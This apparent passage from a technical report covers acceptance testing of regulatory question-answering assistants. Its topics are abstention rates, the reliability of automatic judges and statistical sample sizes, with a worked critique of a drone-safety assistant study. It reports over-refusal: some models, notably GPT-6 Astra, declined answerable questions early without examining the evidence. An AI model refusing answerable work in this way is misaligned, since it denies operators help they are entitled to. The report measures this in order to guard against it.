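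The products also differed in what they did when the search found little. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the answer was in the documents, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations. Declining was right in those 258 cases given the evidence the product had, and the failure was in the search. Google's search attached passages to almost every request, so its model almost never received an empty result, and it answered from whatever passages it got.

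Several features of the test limit the comparison:

- OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai's did not, which makes its low violation rate more impressive.
- Google's product ran a cheaper Flash model, because a usage limit ruled out the Pro version. The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible for every product.
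- The researchers describe checking the document collected for each question. Another of the 1,000 documents could still contain an answer, in which case a "violation" would be a grounded response.

The products may also have changed since August, so a buyer should repeat the test on the version offered for sale. The test is easy to adapt to regulations. The tester removes a provision from the corpus, along with any guidance that restates it, and asks a question that depends on that provision. After recording the response, the tester puts the provision back and asks again.

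### Results on current models

*EarthRecord* (2026) includes newer models, but its questions are about land changes seen in satellite images. The models work as agents that choose which images and maps to open. They can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and this is the correct answer to 12 of them. Each model answered those 12 three times, making 36 runs per model. The table compares these runs with 219 runs on "recognition" questions, which the available evidence can answer.

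| Model | Correct abstentions, of 36 runs | Over-refusals on recognition questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both recognised nearly every case of insufficient evidence. They did much better than the older models in the text-based tests, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison and 12 questions is a small sample. However, GPT-6 Astra abstained on recognition questions about nine times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, including 12 that Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly every time.

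GPT-6 Astra and two related models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, usually gave up early on these questions. They typically abstained after only two or three steps, without opening an image, compared with five to ten steps when they answered. An assistant that searches regulations step by step could fail in the same way by reporting, after one quick search, that it found no rule. When it refuses to answer, it should therefore list what it searched so that an operator can tell whether it looked in the right place.

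## Automatic judges: how far can their labels be trusted?

Automatic judges produced many of the figures on grounding and abstention cited so far, including those for RefusalBench, DeclineCraft and the commercial products. A single test can need thousands of labels, and few organisations can pay experts to write them all. A tester who uses a judge instead has to know how often it is wrong and whether its errors make the results look better or worse.

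### Two kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a small model trained only to read a piece of source text and a claim, and to output probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Such classifiers need little compute, but Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that the classifiers handle only short texts or lack the reasoning that the task can require. Comparing one sentence at a time avoids the length limit, but it can make a rule and its exception look contradictory, as probably happened with RePASs.

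A prompted language model takes instructions, the source text and a claim or whole answer as input and outputs a label, often with a reason. It can process a long regulation at once. Malin and colleagues found that language models used as judges usually match human judgement better than other automatic measures do.

Some judges combine features of both. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language model of the same name that labels a claim "grounded" or "hallucinated" and cites the document to justify the label. The model was scored on balanced accuracy, which gives grounded and hallucinated claims equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. It scored 84.0% on RAGTruth, a set of answers from RAG systems, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. Much larger models did little better on ExpertQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored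 86.1% on RAGTruth and 60.9% on ExpertQA. Errors in the human labels may explain part of the drop, but a judge's score on general text is a poor guide to its accuracy on specialised text.

Regulations have several features that can mislead a judge. The examples in this table are invented.

| Feature | Claim to check | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Long passage | The drone may fly 700 feet high beside a 300-foot tower | A classifier cuts off the text before the exception for structures and labels the claim contradicted |
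| "Unless" clause | No small drone may ever fly above 400 feet | The judge matches the claim with the general limit and labels it supported |
| Negation | The drone must stay no more than 500 feet below a cloud | The rule says "no less than", but the wording is so similar that the judge labels the claim supported |
| Number | The general height limit is 122 metres | The text gives 400 feet, and the judge labels the claim unsupported |
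| Table | A warehouse needs two exits | The judge reads the figure from the row for offices |
| Cross-reference | A drone may not carry gasoline | The text lacks the definition of hazardous material, but the judge supplies it from parametric knowledge and labels the claim supported |

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects a judge's labels. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on about 400 answers that people had labelled. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded answers as grounded. With another, it passed only 18% of them but rejected 39% of the grounded answers. The lenient prompt had the higher overall accuracy (84% against 64%) because most of the answers were grounded. A tester should therefore report a judge's error rates on grounded and ungrounded answers separately.

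### Comparisons with human labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit systems for a common test. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 web-search topics. For each sentence, the model and the assessor labelled whether the first cited passage supported it fully, partially or not at all.

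On 22 topics, human assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of 6,742 cases. The assessors found no support in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in only 18%, so it was more lenient. On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, but seeing the label probably influenced the assessors. Experts checking an automatic judge should therefore label each claim before seeing the judge's label.

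GPT-4o sometimes overlooked unsupported details at the end of a sentence or treated similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", as the same. Confusing a drone's owner with its operator in this way could assign a legal duty to the wrong person. The assessors also missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of passages, and may sometimes have relied on their own knowledge of the topic.

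GPT-4o was much better at ranking whole systems. The Kendall's τ between its rankings and the assessors' was above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, although the model's scores for individual questions varied more.

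An automatic judge can rank systems well and still score them all too high. In the 2025 track, NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 used the same lists of essential facts to measure what share of those facts each system's answers contained. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors to all 20 systems that both scored, including one that received 0.50 from GPT-4.1 and 0.37 from the assessors. A buyer could use such a judge to choose between two assistants, but not to decide whether either one reaches a fixed pass mark.

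*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests judges on 320 answers with human labels. Its published rates imply that 252 of these answers were grounded and 68 were not. The table shows the results for the two judges the paper selected.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | Measured ungrounded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 36% | 21% |
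| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23% | 21% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the ungrounded answers, but its estimate of their share is almost right because the 42 grounded answers it wrongly flagged roughly cancel the 35 ungrounded ones it missed. These errors would no longer cancel if the share of ungrounded answers were different.

### An audit of cardiology answers

Few studies check every claim a judge flags. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did so in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. Like safety regulations, these guidelines contain many numerical thresholds and change every few years.

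GPT-5.4 answered from what it had learned in training, so that errors would occur naturally. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search configurations.

The smaller model flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. The researchers examined all of them, and a physician reviewed the ones they had classed as hallucinations.

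| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the flag is wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Counting every flag as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the number found. The percentages are less precise than 606 cases would suggest, because the flags cover only 160 distinct claims.

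To look for missed errors, the physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' labels. Five were wrong, all by small margins, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 errors the judge caught. By this estimate, the judge caught about 39% of all errors, with a range of 23% to 75% across the interval.

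### How far experts agree

The physician was the study's only clinical expert, so another might have labelled some claims differently. Raw agreement between two labellers can also look better than it is. If 95% of claims are sound, a judge that labels every claim "supported" agrees with a perfect expert 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

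Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that passes everything gets 0. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), which concerns tools for assessing news, reports 86.7% raw agreement between its judge and human assessors but a kappa of 0.50.

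Similar average scores can also hide disagreement about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.40. For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters did.

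Experts can agree closely when the task is narrow. In *PULSAR* (2026), a study of business document search, three experts marked whether each of 64 listed facts appeared in two systems' answers. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.89. The facts came from only 15 questions, but the result supports giving experts a checklist of conditions instead of asking for an overall impression.

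Agreement was weaker in other studies, including the one on sufficiency labels. For the TREC study, Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed. On the topics that assessors had labelled unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. This shows that some apparent judge errors are human errors, but it doesn't measure how often people agree overall, because the sample contained only disputed cases.

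People can also agree on a wrong label. Ispas and colleagues reviewed 400 answers on which student annotators had reached 92% agreement, and still had to correct some of the labels. Some answers marked correct had nothing in common with the reference answer. Before testing a judge, two experts should independently label the same sample and resolve any disagreements. They may need written rules for cases such as converted units or a true statement that the passage does not support.

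### How judge errors distort a measured rate

Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 claims, of which 2% are hallucinated, and the judge catches 80% of the hallucinated claims but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| **Total** | **200** | **9,800** | **10,000** |

The measured rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and only 160 of the 650 flags (25%) are correct. Sound claims outnumber hallucinated ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the flags.

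False flags distort the answer-level hallucination rate more than the claim-level rate. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 18 sound claims has a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) of getting at least one false flag and being counted as hallucinated.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be recovered. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate, *m* the measured rate, *s* the share of hallucinated claims that the judge catches, and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then

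*m* = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *h* = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is also used for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automatic judges and shows how to calculate a confidence interval.

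The tester has to estimate *s* and *f* from expert-labelled claims, and a small error in *f* changes the corrected rate substantially. In the example, the corrected rate is 3.3% if *f* is really 4%, but 0.7% if *f* is 6%. With 200 expert-labelled sound claims, the uncertainty in *f* alone gives the corrected rate a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 2% from zero.

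At such a low rate, the tester would do better without the judge. If experts labelled 200 random claims from the assistant and found 2% hallucinated, the interval would be only about ±2 points. A method called prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on the expert-labelled claims)

The weight λ is smaller when the judge is less informative. With the judge in this example, the best λ is about 0.24, and the interval narrows only from ±1.9 to ±1.8 points.

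#### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the expert labels are right, that *s* is greater than *f*, and that both are the same for the labelled claims as for the claims under test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the two samples are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, with error rates estimated from 164 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

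A judge's error rates can vary with the model that wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *s* − *f*, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. On biology exam questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for two models can make the less accurate model appear clearly better. A tester comparing two drone assistants therefore needs expert labels for both, and new labels when a supplier changes the underlying model.

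### Self-preference and shared blind spots

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly. Jacovi and colleagues average the scores of a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model because of earlier evidence of this bias. It does not appear in every test. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), o3-mini-high and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second. Self-preference also probably doesn't explain the Gemma judge's trouble with Gemma 3's answers, because Mistral Large, a judge from another company, had a similar gap.

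Averaging scores across judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges rates its own family's answers 6 points too high, the average is still 2 points too high. Excluding that judge from scoring its own family's answers removes the bias, but the assistants may then be scored by different judges, some stricter than others.

A panel of judges can also correct its members' individual mistakes if they make different ones. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 10% and wrongly flags 0.7%. If they all make the same errors, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

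In the cardiology study, the two judges appear to share many errors. GPT-5.4 used the same passages to relabel the 606 claims that the smaller model had flagged. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations and rejected 113 of the 235 wrong flags. Counting only claims that both models flagged would raise the share of correct flags from 47% to 61%, but would miss 50 real hallucinations. Both models come from OpenAI, and GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so judges from another company might have shared fewer errors.

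Judges built on different companies' models can still make the same mistakes. On the disputed TREC pairs that assessors had labelled unaided, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. High agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) selects three judges partly because they agree with the consensus of a larger group, and reports an agreement score of 0.96 among them. Judges selected this way could all miss the same exception in a regulation, such as an "unless" clause.

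| Remedy | What it can fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from a different family than the answering model | Self-preference | Errors common to both families |
| Majority vote across families | One judge's isolated mistakes | Shared mistakes and shared leniency |
| Counting only claims that two judges flag | Many false flags | More missed hallucinations |
| Repeated runs of one judge | Random changes in its labels | Mistakes it makes every time |
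| Correction from expert labels | Bias in the overall rate | Wrong labels on individual claims |

A majority vote among judges is sometimes worse than the best single judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, o3-mini-high alone did better than a panel of three judges on one set of questions.

### Dividing the work between judges and experts

Some tests are affordable only with automatic judges. The second judge in the cardiology study produced 906 labels for $6.34, less than a cent each, whereas the TREC study's budget for human assessors covered only the first citation in each sentence. A developer can also run the same judge after every change to the search or the prompt, and spot a sudden rise in flags before an expert has read anything. Ispas and colleagues show that small open-weight models can do this work, so an organisation can keep confidential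 procedures on its own computers and use the same version of the judge for as long as it likes.

A workable arrangement starts with a simple program that compares the numbers and section references in each claim with those in the source. Masimov and colleagues estimate that checking numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors their physician found in accepted claims.

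The judge then labels every claim, and experts read all the flagged ones. In the example with 10,000 claims, they would read 650 and find 160 of the 200 hallucinations. They should also read claims on which two judges disagree. Of the accepted claims in the cardiology study, the second judge disputed 11, and 3 of those were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

Experts also need to check a random sample of the remaining claims, without seeing the judge's labels, to estimate how many errors the judge misses. When they combine the samples, they should weight each by the share of all claims it represents. Disputed claims made up 11% of the physician's sample but under 4% of accepted claims, so weighting lowered the estimate from 5 errors in 100 to 3.2%.

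Random checks find few of the errors that the judge misses. In the example, the 40 hallucinations that the judge passed are spread over 9,350 claims, so a sample of 300 would contain only about one on average. Experts should therefore grade every answer in full for questions where a wrong answer could cause an accident. They can also look for missing conditions, which judges often overlook.

Some products use a judge to correct answers before the user sees them, and its mistakes can create new errors. The cardiology system automatically rewrote flagged claims. This greatly reduced errors, but 17 of the 49 that remained in the final answers came from the rewriting. A buyer of such a product should have experts compare the answers before and after correction.

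## What an acceptance test can show: a drone-safety assistant worked through

An acceptance test checks whether a system's behaviour meets written requirements before an organisation puts it into use. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) presents an assistant for drone risk assessment, along with its requirements, acceptance criteria and first results. The researchers work at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, and the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation supported the project.

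The assistant uses European material on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a step-by-step analysis of a flight's risks on the ground and in the air, and on the Pre-defined Risk Assessment (PDRA), a ready-made version for common types of flight. It works as a chatbot that answers questions about these procedures. It also has a second function, in which the user chooses from fixed categories for the drone's mass, the altitude, the airspace, the area below and whether the pilot keeps the drone in sight, and the assistant returns four "indicators": the likely regulatory pathway, the initial ground risk, the initial air risk and the expected depth of the assessment.

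The researchers split the rules by hand into one passage per article or guidance entry and used ChatGPT 5.2 to rewrite the tables as prose. The search combines embeddings with BM25 and keeps up to ten passages. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B then writes the answer from at most 12,000 characters of those passages. A grounding test compares answers with the rewritten tables, so it would miss any mistake ChatGPT made in them. A tester should check any answer that depends on a table against the official table.

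### Requirements and measurements

The table compares the main requirements with what the paper measures.

| Requirement | Measurement in the paper |
|---|---|
| Answers "grounded and consistent with sources" | Share of chatbot answers that the retrieved text supports. For the indicators, accuracy against the researchers' own labels |
| Show uncertainty | None |
| Handle empty retrieval gracefully | None |
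| "Similar inputs yield stable outputs" | Agreement between repeated runs with identical inputs |

The researchers cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, but don't test any confidence signal themselves. They observe that the indicators were most reliable in borderline cases when the assistant gave a conditional answer, but don't report how often it did so.

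When retrieval returns nothing, the prompt instructs the model to reply with exactly "I cannot provide an answer for this question". The operator can't tell from this reply whether the search failed or the corpus lacks the rule. The requirements for the indicators instead specify a low-confidence result with a request for clarification. The indicator prompt also instructs the model to return only output in a fixed data format, which the refusal sentence would break, so only a test can show which instruction the model follows.

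Such a test would have to force the search to return nothing. The filter that removes weak passages keeps at least the top result, so ordinary questions will almost never produce an empty result unless the developers switch on an optional relevance threshold.

The acceptance criteria are much weaker than the requirements. The chatbot's criteria apply to "a representative SORA question", so a single good answer could satisfy them. The indicator task only requires the program to return a value for every indicator requested, print the values without crashing and be able to export them to a file, so four wrong values would pass.

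### Checking the results

To test the chatbot, the researchers wrote questions in three styles: in the passage's own terms, with synonyms, and with a different framing. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Wording | Right passage in first 3 | Right passage in first 10 | Grounded | Unsupported | "Chunk used" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage's own terms | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
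| Different framing | 75 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The paper describes five passages with three questions each, or fifteen questions in total and five for each wording. With five questions, each one is worth 20%, so a score of 75% is impossible. The retrieval figures all fit twelve questions, four for each wording. The MRR of 0.800 for the synonym questions also fits if the search ranked the right passage first for three of them and fifth for the other, since (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.800. The test may have used only four of the passages.

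The grounding figures are harder to interpret. "Chunk used" is supposed to be an extra measure of whether the answer drew on the right passage. If it is, then "grounded", "unsupported" and "incomplete" add up to only 50% for questions in the passage's own terms, which leaves half of those answers without a grounding label. The rows add up to 100% only if "chunk used" is a separate class. In that case, some answers in it could also be grounded, so the true share of grounded answers could be higher than the table shows.

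Immordino and colleagues suggest that answers to reframed questions relied on other passages, because groundedness "returned to 50%" while use of the right passage fell to 25%. There were four questions for each wording, so each change reflects a difference of one answer.

The paper also reports that the assistant often left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds when retrieval was weak or the evidence was split across passages. Yet the "incomplete" class is 0% for all three wordings, so these omissions probably occurred in other conversations. This may be the paper's most important observation for a safety regulation, but the paper gives no figure for how often the omissions occurred.

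For the indicators, the researchers ran the assistant ten times on each of five drone operations and took the majority answer as final.

| Indicator | Repeatability (%) | Accuracy of the majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely regulatory pathway | 83.3 | 66.6 |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7 | 80.3 |
| Initial air risk | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| Expected assessment depth | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | **91.7** | **81.8** |

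The averages are right, but the individual repeatability scores do not fit the test described. If each score is the percentage of runs that gave the most common answer, fifty runs per indicator would produce scores in steps of 2 percentage points. The published scores instead fit thirty runs, with 25, 26, 29 or 30 of them in agreement. The paper gives no formula, so a different measure could also explain the scores.

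The accuracy figures are stranger, because majority votes on five operations can only give 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, yet the table reports 66.6% and 80.3%. A score of 66.6% suggests two right out of three, and 80.3% requires at least 61 cases. Either the researchers calculated accuracy in some other way or the table contains errors.

Even if the figures are right, 81.8% is the accuracy of a vote among ten runs, and an operator who asks once gets only one run. If six runs in ten give the right category, the vote is right every time, but a single request is wrong 40% of the time. The paper also doesn't report whether the errors were too lenient or too strict. Wrongly sending an operator to the "Open" pathway, for low-risk flights, could leave the risk unassessed, while wrongly requiring a full SORA only wastes time and money.

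Immordino and colleagues call the two tasks controlled experiments and treat the assistant as decision support that leaves responsibility with human assessors. They think a regulatory assistant is feasible when the search returns the governing text, but that good retrieval isn't sufficient because the model does not always attribute statements to the right evidence. They describe the pathway indicator as less stable and less accurate than the others. They recommend that the assistant refuse to answer when evidence is weak, and propose a separate program that checks each sentence against the passages. These conclusions are reasonable for a prototype. The results would not justify accepting the assistant for use, and the researchers do not claim that they would.

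### How many questions a claim needs

A test measures the error rate on its own questions, but the buyer wants to know the rate on all the questions operators will ask. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the test result. If two out of four answers are grounded, the rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%, so the assistant could be grounding almost none of its answers or nearly all of them.

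A perfect score on a few questions is also weak evidence. Let *p* be the true rate of wrong answers. If the questions are independent, the chance of getting no wrong answers in *n* questions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate that still fits a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well when *n* is larger than about 30, but the exact formula is better for small tests. The assistant's search found the right passage for all four questions that used the passage's own terms. By the exact formula, that result rules out only failure rates above 53%.

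If the assistant answers 300 questions with no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. This supports a claim of "under 1%" because a system with a true error rate of 1% would answer all 300 correctly only 4.9% of the time. To support "under 0.1%", the tester needs about 3,000 answers with no errors. Even a 1% error rate may be less reassuring than it sounds, since it would mean 100 wrong answers a year if operators ask 10,000 questions.

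A test that allows no errors will often reject a good system. The next table shows how many questions a test needs to support an error rate "under 1%" if it allows a few wrong answers, and how often two systems with different true error rates would pass.

| Wrong answers allowed | Questions needed | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
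| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

All three tests give the buyer the same protection against a bad system. The longer ones are fairer to the supplier, but experts have to grade more answers. The tester must choose the row before the test begins. Someone who starts with 299 questions, finds one error and then adds questions until the result looks acceptable no longer has 95% confidence.

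The questions must also be new to the developers. If a supplier corrects the assistant after seeing which questions it failed, an error-free second run on the same questions shows only that those failures are gone. The error rate on other questions could be unchanged.

#### Why paraphrases do not count in full

The formula assumes that each question passes or fails independently. Three wordings of one question are not independent, because they usually depend on the same passage. If the corpus has only the 2018 text on flying over bystanders, every wording of that question will get the wrong answer, while the right text may be enough for all of them to get the right one.

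A standard correction estimates how many independent questions a set of paraphrases is worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of wordings per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions in three wordings each, giving 300 answers, and *ρ* is 0.8. Those answers provide about as much evidence as 300/2.6, or 115, independent questions. If all 300 are right, the result supports an error rate under 2.6% instead of under 1%.

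The Swiss test has the same limitation, since its twelve questions probably come from only four passages. Repeated runs add even less, because ten runs on five operations measure repeatability but still cover only five operations. Paraphrases still help test whether the search works with different wording, so a tester can include them and count each group of paraphrases once.

#### Real and synthetic questions

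The limit of 3/*n* applies only to questions like those in the test. A question written from a passage tends to share its vocabulary, and its answer is always in the corpus. The Swiss assistant's index also repeats each passage's title twice to improve matches with formal terms. This helps explain why the retrieval score was perfect for questions in the passage's own terms and dropped when the researchers changed the framing. Keyword search likewise did far better on ObliQA's generated questions than on questions from Korean petitioners.

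Immordino and colleagues expect real operators to mix up categories, use informal terms, or leave out facts such as the drone's class marking or the population density below it. They want the assistant to ask for the missing facts, but their test questions do not measure whether it does.

The best source of test questions is a random sample of those that operators have already sent to the aviation authority or the company's safety office. It reflects how often each subject comes up, but it may contain very few of the rare questions where a mistake could cause an accident. The tester can add a set of those and report its results separately. Synthetic questions can fill gaps, such as rules that have just come into force.

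### Weighting errors by consequence

A single error rate counts a wrong section number the same as telling a pilot that an illegal flight is allowed. A tester can instead give each type of error a weight and add up the weighted errors. In this invented example, two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Error | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits a flight that the rule prohibits | 100 | 4 | 1 |
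| Omits a condition that the operator must meet | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Prohibits a lawful flight | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Gives the right answer but cites the wrong section | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| **Number of errors** | | **20** | **60** |
| **Weighted total** | | **490** | **329** |

B makes three times as many errors as A but has the lower weighted total, because it rarely permits a prohibited flight. The weights are a judgement about harm, so the people responsible for safety should set them before anyone sees the results, as with the penalty for wrong answers in the earlier section on uncertainty. They also need to decide how to class each kind of omission, since leaving out the cloud limit beside the tower effectively permits a prohibited flight.

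The weighted total is very uncertain because it depends mostly on the rarest errors. A difference of four such errors against one could easily be chance, and the ranking could have changed if each assistant had made one more or one fewer. The total can also let many harmless successes make up for a dangerous failure.

A separate limit for the most serious errors avoids the second problem. One such error in 1,000 questions is evidence of a rate below about 0.5%, and four are evidence of a rate below about 0.9%. If the organisation requires a rate below 0.5%, B passes this limit with one serious error and A fails it with four, regardless of their other errors.

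### Criteria that a system can fail

The Swiss requirements become testable once someone specifies the condition, the measure, the threshold and the sample. The thresholds below are examples, and an organisation would choose its own. Each sample is the smallest that can support its threshold with 95% confidence, or slightly larger. As far as possible, each question should concern a different provision.

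| Original requirement | Condition | Measure | Threshold | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The corpus contains the answer | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Under 5% | 300 questions, at most 8 failures |
| Consistent with sources | The same questions, checked against the regulation in force | Answers that permit a prohibited flight or omit an essential condition | Under 1% | 300 questions, no failures |
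| Consistent with sources | The corpus holds an old and a new version of a rule | Answers that apply the wrong version | Under 5% | 60 amended provisions, no failures |
| Show uncertainty | The assistant marks each answer "confident" or "check the rule" | Wrong answers among those marked "confident" | Under 1% | 300 "confident" answers, no failures |
| Handle empty retrieval | The tester forces the search to return nothing | Responses that state a rule or fail to report that the search found nothing | Under 5% | 60 questions, no failures |
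| Handle insufficient text | The tester removes the needed provision but leaves related text | Missed abstentions | Under 5% | 60 provisions, no failures |
| Remain useful | The retrieved text is sufficient | Over-refusals | Under 10% | 300 questions, at most 20 failures |
| Stable outputs | Each operation appears in three wordings, with five runs of each | Operations for which the decision or an essential condition changes | Under 5% | 60 operations, no failures |

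The original criteria don't cover insufficient text or usefulness. Without the limit on over-refusals, an assistant that refused every question would pass most of the other tests. The uncertainty test needs a similar safeguard, such as requiring the assistant to mark at least 80% of its right answers "confident".

The table omits retrieval scores because operators act on answers, but the scores help explain failures. With this assistant, the right passage could rank in the top ten and still be left out of the prompt if longer passages used up the 12,000-character limit.

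Experts should label the answers in such a test, since an automatic judge's error rate could easily exceed a 1% threshold. These thresholds are demanding. In the Luxembourg study of legal systems, the lowest share of hallucinated answers was 4.2%, for one system on 71 questions. That result appears to pass the grounding threshold, but with so few questions the true rate could be above 10%. An organisation whose assistant fails can restrict it to lower-risk questions, have someone verify every answer, or decide not to use it, but it should not relax the threshold just because the result was close.

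### What official bodies require

Medicines regulators have produced the most detailed proposals. *Annex 22* is a draft supplement to the good manufacturing practice rules of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates. It would exclude large language models from critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs would be allowed there, and the Swiss assistant would not meet that condition. In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for ensuring that a language model's output is suitable.

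Several of the draft's requirements for other kinds of model would also suit an assistant that answers from regulations:

- A subject expert is responsible for the acceptance criteria, and someone approves them before testing starts.
- The criteria are at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- The test data cover common and rare cases, and each subgroup is large enough for adequate statistical confidence. Subgroups can reflect severity.
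- Developers have no access to the test data, and the organisation records how many times it has used them.
- The use of generative AI to write test data or labels needs a full justification.
- After any change to the model or the system, the organisation evaluates whether to test again.

To check that the assistant matches the existing process, as required, the organisation has to know how often its staff get such questions wrong without it. Immordino and colleagues did not measure this. An accuracy of 81.8% would be an improvement if assessors working alone reached 70%, but a decline if they reached 95%.

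The ban on language models may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) page *Good manufacturing practice* reports that a 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect hallucinations, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting that June, give early 2027 as the annex's expected publication date.

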